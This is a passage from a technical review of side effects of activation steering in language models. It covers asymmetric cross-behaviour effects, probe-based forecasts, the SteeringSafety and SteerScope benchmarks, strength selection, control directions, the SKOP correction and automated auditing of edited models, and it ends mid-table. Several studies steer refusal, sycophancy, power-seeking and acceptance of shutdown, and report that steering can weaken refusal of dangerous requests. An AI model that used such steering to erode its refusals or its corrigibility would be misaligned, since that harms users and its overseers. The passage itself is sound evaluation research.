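Researchers often judge the risk of a steering vector by its cosine similarity to the direction of a behaviour they want to protect. For directions of length one, this is

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = v_i^{\top}v_j = v_j^{\top}v_i.$$

The value is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered, but the side effects can differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Stricter tests on each pair confirmed all 39 cases in Gemma-3-4B, 89 of the 90 with enough data in Gemma-3-12B, and 46 of 53 in Qwen2.5-7B. Any symmetric measure makes the same prediction for both directions, so it must be wrong about one of them in these pairs.

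Ong and colleagues used cosine similarity to predict the effects of behaviours left out of the fit, and it explained 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best of several variants reached 23%, but the best variant differed between models, so a user would have needed to measure the matrix first to choose it.

Asymmetry only partly explains why cosine similarity predicts these effects poorly. The matrix of effects splits into a symmetric part and an antisymmetric part, in which the two effects of a pair are equal and opposite. The antisymmetric part held 35% to 41% of the squared effects, so an ideal symmetric measure could still have explained around 60%. Cosine similarity explains far less, so it must also be a poor guide to the symmetric part. Similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal in any model, so a low value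 is not evidence that steering with a vector will leave refusal unchanged.

Results from a larger model offer some support. Yap (2026), in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, steered five traits of an AI agent in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, about three billion of them active per token. The traits were autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference. No two vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.086, yet all five made the model less likely to ask the user for help, even the one for deference. Most of the vectors act at different layers, which makes their cosines hard to interpret, but those for tool use and risk calibration share a layer and are nearly at right angles.

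Yap concludes that the vectors all affect a single disposition to act independently. The scoring makes this less certain, because a run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user anything, so a model that stops calling tools altogether also gets the full score. The vectors for persistence and risk calibration had the largest effects on this score, and they mostly suppressed questions without replacing them with other actions.

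*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) makes vectors orthogonal before adding several at once, but reports that some interference remains. For example, warmth and sycophancy were still linked after this correction because hardly any of the training examples were warm without being sycophantic. In an audit of 53 traits, *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the result of steering two traits together depended on whether the model showed them by default.

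*PERSONA* (2026) describes a more predictable side effect. Steering towards nervousness also made a model more careless, as the correlation between the two traits would suggest, but carelessness rose only 18% as much as nervousness. The matrices contain many other pairs of traits that behave as expected, as well as pairs that do not.

### Forecasting from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues built a forecast that treats the steered and the scored behaviour differently. It needs between 1,288 and 2,039 answers from the unsteered model, about a hundredth of what the full matrix requires, and works in three steps:

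1. For every behaviour $j$, they fit a linear probe $r_j$, which estimates the judge's rating from the activations four or five layers after the steered one.
2. They fit a matrix $W$ that predicts those later activations from the activations at the steered layer.
3. They pass the steering direction through $W$ and measure how strongly the result moves the probe.

The forecast for steering $i$ and scoring $j$ is therefore

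$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (Wv_i)^{\top} r_j.$$

Suppose behaviour A has the direction $(1, 0)$ and the probe $(1, -1)$, behaviour B has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the probe $(0.5, 1)$, and $W$ leaves everything unchanged. Steering A then raises the score for B by 0.5, while steering B lowers the score for A by 0.2. The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.6 in both cases.

The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for steered behaviours not used to tune the forecast. The last row gives the highest correlation possible given the noise in the measurements.

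| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Cosine similarity after whitening | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe only, without $W$ | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
| Probe and $W$ | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Limit set by noise | 0.827 | 0.890 | 0.907 |

The forecast is better than the alternatives but far from the limit. These figures cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could detect reliably, and the correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30 for all 67. Most of the error comes from the probes, since giving them the real change in activations instead of the predicted one improved the result only modestly in the Gemma models and not at all in Qwen2.5-7B.

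Ong and colleagues also looked at the tenth of entries with the largest predicted effects. The forecast gave the right direction, up or down, for 68%, 78% and 71% of them in the three models. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right for 50% to 58%. Cosine similarity was right for 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, and the differences from the forecast are within the margin of error. Cosine similarity can therefore still be useful for the direction of its most confident predictions, even though it fails as a guide to the whole matrix. The forecast's clearer advantage is that it also covers behaviours that have no working steering vector.

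The forecast's main weakness is that it flagged only 18% to 23% of the largest tenth of effects, so a developer who tested only the flagged behaviours would miss about four out of five of them. When it did flag one of these large effects, it predicted the direction correctly at least 90% of the time.

The size of a side effect depends mostly on which behaviour is scored, because some behaviours shift easily whatever the steering is for. The five behaviours with the largest average response to other vectors showed large effects 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 25% to 34% for the forecast's top five. Calculating those averages requires first measuring how other vectors affect each behaviour in the same model. A forecast can help a developer decide what to test first and which direction of change to expect, but the developer has to run the steered model to find out whether the change happens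 and how large it is.

### Nine safety perspectives

Earlier studies that Ong and colleagues cite found that steering towards harmless aims can weaken a model's refusal of dangerous requests. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) combined 18 existing datasets into a benchmark for side effects on safety. It covers nine perspectives: refusal, explicit and implicit bias, two forms of hallucination, social behaviours (such as sycophancy), reasoning, honesty and factual accuracy, and moral and political judgement. They used five steering methods to try to change refusal, hallucination or bias in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

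They call the unintended changes entanglement. With $y_d$ for the unsteered model's score on dataset $d$, $y_d^{*}$ for the steered model's score, and $D$ for the datasets outside the steered perspective, they define it as

$$\mathrm{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}(y_d^{*} - y_d)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large changes more weight but, like an average KL divergence, the result doesn't show whether the change is concentrated or spread out. Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a loss. Siu and colleagues therefore separated harmful from beneficial changes in an appendix. Of 990 changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and the rest were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger and made up 84.3% of the sum of squares.

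The table gives entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share of the squared changes in brackets. It omits political views, where neither direction of change counts as harm.

| Aim of the steering | Social behaviours | Moral judgement | Honesty and accuracy | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less refusal | 12.9 (99%) | 9.7 (92%) | 6.6 (30%) | 0.9 (93%) |
| Less hallucination | 4.2 (62%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.1 (61%) | 1.1 (91%) |
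| Less bias | 3.7 (67%) | 3.4 (93%) | 3.1 (76%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Individual results were much worse than these averages. Scores for social behaviours fell by up to 76%, and weakening refusal lowered scores on everyday moral questions by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right in one model and 28% to the left in another, so even the direction of a side effect in one model is a poor guide to its direction in the next. In an additional experiment, steering improved Llama-3.1-8B's moral judgement by up to 21.2%, but two of the methods that improved it also made the model more biased.

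In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues discarded any vector that changed next-token predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, entanglement for refusal and hallucination often more than doubled, although substantial side effects remained even with it. They also tried steering only when the prompt resembled those the vector was meant for. This reduced entanglement for the same two behaviours but worked poorly for bias, because questions about bias looked so much like ordinary instructions that steering was applied too often.

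### What a fixed list and an AI judge can miss

Ong and colleagues fixed their list of 67 behaviours in advance and didn't prune it afterwards, which kept them from selecting the behaviours that happened to give striking results. But the list doesn't include political opinion, so the shifts that Siu and colleagues found would have gone unnoticed. Finding unlisted changes requires comparing what the two models write.

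*SteeringSafety* has the opposite gap. It allows at most 64 tokens per answer, and one token for multiple-choice questions, so it can capture little of the change in elaboration that dominates all three matrices. The reasoning scores in its main results also come from multiple-choice questions that the model had to answer immediately. These scores show that steering seldom changed the chosen letter, but they give little evidence about longer chains of reasoning. On the political questions, 35% of the answers from steered Gemma-2-2B and 67% of those from steered Llama-3.1-8B were not valid options. Siu and colleagues therefore compared the probabilities of the two options, so the reported shifts may not match what a user would read.

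A side effect can appear only on prompts where the affected behaviour could occur. A vector may stop a model from adding tests to its code, but a prompt about a lost astronaut won't reveal this. Ong and colleagues average over all six contexts, so an effect of 0.6 points that occurs only in the 16 coding prompts becomes an entry of 0.1, about the smallest their design can detect. Their list of behaviours includes tutoring skills, such as changing an explanation when a learner is confused, but none of the contexts is a tutoring session. Finding no side effect on such a skill is therefore weak evidence that steering leaves it unchanged.

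The ratings are the least certain part. A second AI judge from a different model family ranked a subset of the answers almost the same way as the first (correlation 0.93), but both judges could make the same mistakes. One of the researchers also rated 20 answers for each of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, starting from drafts written by a language model. Agreement reached the standard set beforehand, a rank correlation of 0.70, for only four behaviours, including empathy and the detection of harmful intent. The lowest correlation was 0.30. For the other eleven behaviours, the matrix shows that steering changes something the judge responds to consistently, but this may not be what a person would mean by the behaviour's name.

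## Steering strength chosen on some benchmarks and checked on others

A steering vector has no natural strength, so researchers usually try several and keep the one that does best on some test. Its score on that test may overstate how well it works elsewhere. Part of its lead over the other strengths may be luck, which will not repeat on new questions, and a strength chosen to preserve certain abilities may harm others not considered in the choice. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) measured both problems using difference-of-means vectors like those of Panickssery and colleagues. The experiments tested seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, in four chat models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with seven or eight billion parameters.

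### Choose, freeze, then test

The procedure has five steps:

1. Build a vector for each behaviour at every layer from one set of examples.
2. On a second set, find the layer where steering in both directions changes the behaviour most. The behaviour score is the average probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, out of two options.
3. At that layer, try four strengths in each direction and rule out those that cost too much on three protected benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions.
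4. Keep the remaining strength with the largest effect on the behaviour, or leave the model unsteered if none qualifies.
5. Freeze the setting, then test it on a third set of behaviour examples and on new questions from the same three benchmarks.

For a strength $\alpha$, let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on benchmark $k$. Step 3 allows the strength only if

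$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. For example, if accuracy on one benchmark falls by 1 point, with an interval from −2.5 to 0.5, the strength meets a budget of 3 points on that benchmark but not a budget of 1. A frozen setting survives step 5 if it meets the same condition on the new questions and still clearly moves the behaviour in the intended direction.

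Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 combinations for each budget.

| Budget | Combinations with a usable strength | Survived both tests | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

Almost none of the behavioural gain was due to luck. Across the 109 different settings that Raj froze, the average gain in probability was 0.125 on the examples used to choose the settings and 0.124 on new ones, and the two sets of gains had a rank correlation of 0.945. Changing the subject of the questions mattered more. In cases where sycophancy vectors clearly worked on their own subject, they kept a median of 46.5% of their effect when moved from questions about language research to political ones, or the other way round.

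Most of the failures at the tightest budget were on the protected benchmarks. Of the 24 settings, 23 still changed the behaviour, but only 9 met the budget on new questions. Raj notes that wide confidence intervals may explain part of this, and a rough calculation supports the point. Suppose steering corrects as many answers as it spoils, so accuracy stays the same. On 1,500 questions, the lower end of the interval drops below −1 point once about 4% of the answers have switched, and below −3 points once about 35% have. A setting that does no net harm can therefore easily fail the 1-point budget. The procedure also tends to pick settings near the limit, because stronger steering usually has a larger effect, and these settings can easily exceed the limit on new questions.

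The benchmark that came closest to the limit also differed between models. It was often MMLU in Llama 3.1 and HellaSwag in the other three, so applying the limit to only one of them would have allowed settings that damaged the other.

### Abilities outside the budget

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget, unchanged, on two tasks that had not been used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the loss allowed on the protected benchmarks. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by an average of 6.63%. Both changes tended to be larger where the steering vector was longer relative to the model's normal activations (rank correlations of 0.57 for GSM8K and 0.82 for WikiText-2).

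The GSM8K figure is uncertain. Only 14 of the 56 combinations showed a clear fall, and the confidence intervals of the other 42 included zero. Each combination was tested on 64 questions, so the average loss amounts to six or seven answers. If a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong, the margin of error would be about 11 points, and the test would often miss a real fall of 10 points. Still, chance alone would produce only one or two clear falls among the 56 combinations. All of them used the same 64 questions, so their results are not independent.

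The test format may explain part of the gap. On the protected benchmarks, the model only chooses among given answers, whereas on GSM8K it writes out several steps of reasoning with the vector added at every token. A small disturbance can then cause an early mistake that makes the later steps wrong.

The behaviours themselves also looked different in free text. Raj had each model answer 24 open-ended prompts for each of three behaviours, then used GPT-5.6 Sol to rate the answers from 0 to 4 without telling it which model or setting had produced them.

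| Behaviour | Steered against it | Unsteered | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Steering changed only sycophancy as intended in both directions. Steering against hallucination slightly increased it, although the same frozen vectors had moved two-option answers on TruthfulQA in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. Nobody compared the AI judge's scores with human ratings, so small differences in the table may not be meaningful.

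Llama 3.1 was still writing after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 prompts when steered against refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj removed these prompts before the rating, along with the matching answers from the other settings, so the scores in the table leave out the most obvious failures. A multiple-choice test cannot detect this problem because the model never has to end an answer by itself.

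Even a test of free-text answers can miss a failure that takes several turns to appear. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered two models, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, towards honesty or compassion while a system prompt told them to behave badly. They chose the steering strength on single answers, aiming for the strongest effect that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence score. In conversations of five or ten turns, adding a constant vector made the models repeat themselves heavily, within and across turns. Two other methods, which change a token's activation only if it lies on the wrong side of a learned boundary, caused much less repetition and preserved more of the models' performance on general benchmarks.

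### Whole curves instead of single settings

Comparing steering methods at one strength each can mislead, since a method that barely changes the model will also have few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests most methods at 5 to 14 strengths each and plots the side effects against the intended effect. Its evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods in two Gemma-2 models, with two and nine billion parameters. Four of the methods, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning, are baselines that don't edit activations.

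The aim in every case is to make the model bring a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. An AI judge rates how clearly an answer expresses the concept, from 0 to 2. Another 11 of the suite's 15 metrics measure side effects, including losses of relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematical ability and resistance to harmful requests. The remaining three concern performance in other languages and dependence on training data. With $d_j$ for the loss on side-effect metric $j$ as a share of that metric's full range, the combined side effect is

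$$S = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} d_j.$$

A value of 0.10 thus means that the metrics fell by an average of 10% of their range.

Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than the better kind of prompting also had a larger combined side effect. For methods with adjustable strength, concept expression and side effects generally grew together. A-PSR, which learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength for each token, raised concept expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. It beat prompting on the usual summary score, which covers only concept expression, relevance and fluency, but lost that advantage on the wider set of metrics.

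Weighting the 11 metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. When all sets were equally likely, the result held in more than 99.8% of cases for both models. When the weights heavily favoured a few metrics, it held in 89% and 92%. However, this shows only that no method was better than prompting on both counts. This form of prompting has one fixed strength, and some activation methods can produce a stronger effect for users who accept the side effects.

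Some of the loss of relevance comes from the task itself and is not strictly a side effect, because a model that has to mention an unrelated concept in an answer about cooking will stray somewhat from cooking. But prompting, which has the same aim, caused a much smaller loss.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether the trade-off holds outside English. They chose one steering strength for each method using English instructions, then used the same strength for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives the smaller model's changes on the 0-to-2 scale, compared with the unsteered model in the same language. HyperSteer uses a second network to generate a steering vector from a description of the concept, and FLAS uses a second network to move activations in several small steps.

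| Method | Concept gain: English | Concept gain: other languages | Relevance loss: English | Relevance loss: other languages | Fluency loss: English | Fluency loss: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
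| FLAS | 1.06 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.15 | 0.28 |

The intended effect often carried over to other languages while the side effects grew. Of the 13 methods that worked well enough in English to compare, including prompting and fine-tuning, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages than in English, and 9 reduced fluency more. On the larger model, 14 of 15 methods reduced relevance more and 10 reduced fluency more. A developer who checked only whether the concept still appeared in Korean answers would conclude that HyperSteer works as well as in English, although it reduces relevance more than twice as much in Korean.

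Difference of means, the standard method in research on side effects, had one of the poorer trade-offs. Methods that train their intervention generally did better, so results for difference-of-means vectors may overstate the damage that newer methods cause.

A few weak interventions improved scores on other tasks. When Yang and colleagues reversed the direction of some interventions that had raised MMLU accuracy in the smaller model, the gain disappeared or became a loss, so it depended on the direction and not just on disturbing the model slightly.

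### Whether any disturbance would do the same

Reversing a vector is one of several controls for generic disruption, meaning changes that almost any interference with the activations would cause. Others replace the vector with a direction that should have no connection to the behaviour:

- A random direction of the same length shows what any push of that size does.
- A label-shuffled direction comes from the same pairs of examples, but with the two members of each pair swapped at random. This is meant to remove only the link with the behaviour.
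- A KL-matched direction is random, with its strength adjusted until it changes next-token predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector does. Directions of equal length can differ greatly in how much they disturb a model.

In each of the 109 frozen settings, Raj compared the real vector with 20 random, 20 KL-matched and 20 label-shuffled directions. The real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.124, and none of the three kinds of control averaged more than 0.004. Opposite effects can cancel out in an average, so the spread of the controls matters too. The real vector exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random directions in 96% of settings, of the KL-matched ones in 84%, and of the label-shuffled ones in only 72.5%. In Llama 3.1, the share for label-shuffled directions was 53%.

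Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, explain why shuffled directions are such a demanding comparison. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the two activations of pair $i$, and $u$ the direction of the real vector, which is the average of these differences scaled to length one. Shuffling gives every $d_i$ a random sign before averaging. Over $n$ pairs, the part of the result that lies along $u$ typically has a size of $\mathrm{rms}(d_i^{\top}u)/\sqrt{n}$, where rms is the root mean square, and the whole vector has a length of about $\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)/\sqrt{n}$. The typical size of the cosine between the shuffled and real vectors is therefore about

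$$A = \frac{\mathrm{rms}(d_i^{\top}u)}{\mathrm{rms}(\|d_i\|)}.$$

If every difference has length 5 and extends 3 units along $u$, the cosine between a shuffled vector and $u$ is typically about 0.6 in size, however many pairs the researcher collects. Shuffled vectors can thus point largely in the same direction as the real one, or in the opposite one.

Luo and colleagues tested an anti-sycophancy steering vector in Qwen3-14B against 960 control directions, which they adjusted to produce almost the same KL divergence as the real vector. The real vector raised the behaviour score by 4.23. A third of the controls were random directions in the space spanned by the eight directions along which activations vary most.

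| Control | Typical size of cosine with the real vector | 95th percentile of effect | Controls with a larger effect than the real vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 2.35 | 0 of 320 |
| Random within eight main directions | 0.34 | 3.84 | 0 of 320 |
| Label-shuffled | 0.58 | 4.12 | 4 of 320 |

All four shuffled directions that did better than the real vector had a cosine with it above 0.8, so they were nearly copies of it. Failing to beat such a control doesn't show that a vector is unspecific. Beating random directions is also limited evidence that a vector is specific, because many different directions would do so. Directions with a cosine of only about 0.3 with the real vector had 73% of its full effect.

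Even purely random directions had, on average, 26.5% of the real vector's effect. Perhaps the model strongly preferred the sycophantic answer, and any disturbance weakened that preference. Without a control, a researcher would have attributed the whole effect to the vector's specific direction.

The SteerCheck protocol turns these lessons into six steps:

1. Fix the amount of disruption in advance, as a KL divergence on neutral prompts.
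2. Use only those prompts to set the strength of the real vector and of every control.
3. Compare each direction's effect with its cosine to the real vector.
4. Report how closely any shuffled controls resemble the real vector.
5. Report separately whether the score changes, whether the vector beats its controls, whether reversing it reverses the effect, and whether accuracy changes.
6. Before concluding that a vector has no specific effect, check that the test can detect a known one.

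The sycophancy vector did not pass the complete test. At a significance threshold of 1%, its average effect beat both kinds of random direction but not the shuffled ones. The test also covers the questions on which steering works worst, and there the vector beat none of the controls. Luo and colleagues rightly treat this as a failure to establish a specific effect, not as proof that none exists, since reversing the vector changed the score by −3.90. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed the same kind of test in two models, so the test can be passed.

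A vector could pass all these comparisons and still do something other than its name suggests. A vector against sycophancy, for instance, might make the model contradict users even when they are right. Luo and colleagues therefore used 64 facts, each in one version where the user is wrong and one where the user is right. They tested Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, each with two ways of scoring a set of given answers. Steering improved the score for wrong users in all four cases, but in three of them it lowered the score for users who were right, which looks more like contradicting users than correcting their mistakes.

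The results were again different for free text. In written answers rated by three people, steering made DeepSeek give the correct fact 17 percentage points more often to users who were wrong, with no clear loss for users who were right. Qwen's answers to users who were wrong hardly changed, although it was the only model to pass the two-sided test under one of the scoring methods. The rated answers were at most 64 tokens long, so they are weak evidence about longer conversations.

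### Removing the part of a vector that misdirects attention

Once a broader test has exposed damage, researchers can try to find out which part of the vector causes it. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, did this for steering inside attention heads. They are a different team from the one behind SteerCheck. A head gives each earlier token a weight that depends on how well the token's key vector matches a query vector from the current token. (These keys are separate from the MLP keys that ROME uses to insert facts.) Query steering adds a vector $r$ to the query with strength $\lambda$. For two tokens with keys $k_a$ and $k_b$ of dimension $d'$, the difference between their scores changes by

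$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d'}}\; r^{\top}(k_a - k_b).$$

Only such differences matter, because adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the attention weights unchanged.

In ordinary tasks, an attention head gives most of its attention to a few tokens. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 received 80% of it. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens. Strong steering often moved attention from them to other tokens. A model steered towards power-seeking would then sometimes ignore a number in an arithmetic problem. One problem gave the price of a pizza delivery, but the model replied that "the cost of the pizza is not provided".

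Preventing every shift in attention would also prevent the steering from working, so the method, SKOP, removes only the components of $r$ that move attention between focus tokens and the others. It collects the differences between the keys of the two groups on 4,000 sample texts, finds the few directions that account for 90% of their squared size, and subtracts the part of $r$ that lies along them. If $r = (2, 1)$ and the differences between the two groups lie almost entirely along the first coordinate, the corrected vector is about $(0, 1)$. This vector can still shift attention between tokens of the same group whose keys differ in the second coordinate. SKOP applies the correction only to the 20% of heads most at risk.

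The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Truthfulness and power-seeking are steering targets. The other rows are side-effect tests, averaged over four steering targets.

| Test | Unsteered | Query steering | With SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA, %) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Power-seeking (1 to 4) | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |
| Instruction following (IFBench, %) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
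| ARC-Challenge (%) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| HellaSwag (%) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| GSM8K (%) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the intended effect and reduced the average loss on the four side-effect tests from about 33 points to 4. The comparison makes ordinary query steering look worse than it has to, because Luo and colleagues chose each strength only for its effect on the target. A researcher who set a limit on capability loss, as Raj did, would have used a lower strength. Luo and colleagues also found the same advantage across a range of strengths, so the choice of strength does not explain all of it.

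The sample texts included GSM8K problems, which makes GSM8K a weaker test of whether the protection extends to new tasks. The other three benchmarks were not among the samples, and the losses on them were smaller, so the overlap probably does not explain the result.

A weaker vector would also do less damage, so Luo and colleagues tested whether this explains SKOP's advantage. They shortened the original vectors in the high-risk heads to the length they have after SKOP, without changing their direction. The truthfulness score was practically the same as with SKOP (64.5% against 64.1%), but average accuracy on HellaSwag and GSM8K was 36.4%, compared with 62.6% for SKOP. The gain in accuracy therefore comes from which part of the vector SKOP removes, not from the vector being shorter.

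This kind of damage can be almost invisible on short prompts. In one test, the model had to find a fact in a text while a steering vector made it put its answer in quotation marks. When the text was about 1,000 tokens long, steering lowered accuracy only from 100% to 99.5%. At 16,000 tokens, accuracy was 97.8% without steering, 88.2% with SKOP and 72.6% with ordinary query steering.

SKOP addresses only the steering of queries. Adding a vector to the residual stream, as Raj and most other researchers do, also changes the keys, the information that attention heads copy and the input to the MLP layers. Correcting the queries would not fix any damage caused by those other changes.

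## Automated comparison of what the two models write

A test limited to behaviours chosen in advance, such as Ong and colleagues' list of 67, will miss any change outside that list. The alternative is to give the original and changed models the same prompts and search their answers for differences. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They tried it on a model with ROME edits, which Thibodeau had probed by hand in 2022.

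### From two sets of answers to a tested description

The procedure has six steps:

1. Group a varied collection of prompts by topic.
2. Let both models answer every prompt under the same settings, in at most 112 tokens.
3. Set some prompts in each topic aside. From the others, give GPT-5 about 20 answers by each model and ask it to describe how their content differs, in no more than 100 words.
4. Show a second language model, Qwen3-Next-80B, this description and one answer to a prompt that GPT-5 has not seen. Without knowing which model wrote the answer, it rates from 0 to 100 how well the answer fits the original model.
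5. Repeat this for many answers, half from each model, and test whether the ratings separate the two models better than chance. Across all descriptions from one prompt collection, limit the expected share of false alarms to 5% with the same correction that Ong and colleagues used.
6. Have GPT-5 sort the confirmed descriptions into themes.

Step 4 needs unseen answers because any two sets of 20 answers will differ somehow, even if the same model wrote both. A description of a chance difference will usually fail on new answers.

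Pope and colleagues measure how well a description separates the models by its AUROC, which they call AUC. The AUC that a description needs to pass depends on the number of ratings $N$:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\min} \approx 0.5 + \frac{z}{\sqrt{3N}}.$$

Here $z$ reflects how strict the test is. At the strictest threshold for 135 descriptions, $z$ is about 3.4, so the minimum is 0.64 with 200 ratings and 0.60 with 400. The correction becomes more lenient as more descriptions pass, so weaker ones can then pass too.

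### Personas planted by instruction

Pope and colleagues tested whether the procedure detects a known difference by comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with the same model instructed to answer as a person with a certain trait, such as an interest in music or a belief in Buddhism. They planted 36 traits, one at a time, and ran the audit four times for each. For each trait, they looked only at the 35 topics that concerned the other traits. Another language model judged whether a confirmed description named the planted trait. On a sample of 60 descriptions, the judging model agreed with two human raters 83% and 77% of the time, and the raters agreed with each other 77% of the time.

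On average, 65% of the unrelated topics revealed the planted trait, and at least one did in every run. The share was 88% for a wish to influence the world but only 10% for opposition to LGBTQ rights, which the model seldom expressed even when instructed to.

This task was easier than a real audit. Pope and colleagues chose traits that show clearly in free text, and an instruction to adopt a persona changes a large share of the answers, so the average AUC was high (0.94). Almost every topic produced a confirmed description, but about a third of these descriptions did not name the planted trait. Those still separated the models well, with an average AUC of 0.90, so a description can pass the test without identifying the change that caused the difference.

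### Three changed models

Pope and colleagues then audited three models that had changed in different ways:

- **Reasoning distillation.** The original is Llama-3.1-8B, and the changed model is a version that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of its R1 model.
- **Editing.** The original is Llama-3-8B, and the changed model is the same one after ten ROME edits in a row.
- **Unlearning.** The original is Llama-2-7B, and the changed model is a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter.

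Only the edited model comes from an intervention in the sense used here. The other two were trained further, but they are useful because they show how the audit responds to a very broad change and to a narrow one.

The prompts came from three collections. In the persona prompts, the model has to answer whether it would say a quoted statement from one of 135 categories, such as agreeableness or a desire for power. BOLD consists of the beginnings of Wikipedia sentences, mostly about people, professions, religions and political ideologies. The model has to finish each sentence. TruthfulQA consists of questions about common misconceptions. The table shows how many descriptions passed, averaged over three runs, with their mean AUC in brackets.

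| Changed model | Ratings per description | Persona (135 descriptions) | BOLD (50) | TruthfulQA (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 108 (0.74) | 25 (0.70) | 13 (0.71) |
| Ten ROME edits | 200 | 41 (0.63) | 37 (0.71) | 13 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The distilled model stayed closer to the question, more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own, and rejected harmful ideas more consistently. Differences this broad appear with almost any prompts.

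The unlearning result depends much more on the prompts. None of the 135 descriptions from persona prompts passed, although this was the most sensitive of the three tests. An auditor who used only those prompts would have found no side effects. On BOLD, the changed model more often left blanks, gave generic answers or made false statements. None of the BOLD descriptions mentioned Harry Potter, so the training seems to have weakened the model's recall of other people and facts as well.

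The damage on BOLD was mild, as even the best description had an AUC of only 0.64. With the 200 ratings used for the edited model, many of the ten descriptions would probably have failed, because the minimum AUC needed to pass would have been close to 0.60. The number of confirmed descriptions depends partly on how many ratings the auditor collects, so the rows of the table are not strictly comparable.

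### What changed after ten edits

The ten edits came from zsRE and concerned dates, relatives, universities and places of death. They did fairly well on the usual tests. Accuracy on the new answers rose from 36% to 98% for both the original and rephrased questions. Locality averaged 80%, with a perfect score for five of the edits and 50% for the worst. The locality failures were already a sign that the edits had affected similar subjects, but they did not show what else had changed.

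A standard persona test gave even less indication of side effects. It compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the model's response to each statement. The edits changed this score by an average of only 0.015 across the 135 categories. The change in a category's score was also practically uncorrelated with how well the description from that category separated the models.

The two kinds of test can disagree because a test of the first word misses the rest of the answer. For example, the distilled model's agreement with narcissistic statements changed by only 0.04, but the description for that category had an AUC of 0.90. The original model bluntly endorsed or rejected the statements, whereas the distilled one analysed them step by step.

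For the edited model, GPT-5's summary of one run lists the confirmed descriptions that support each theme. The table shows how many there are for four of the themes. A description can support several themes.

| Theme in the edited model's answers | Persona | BOLD | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns the prompt into a quiz or questionnaire | 32 | 8 | 0 |
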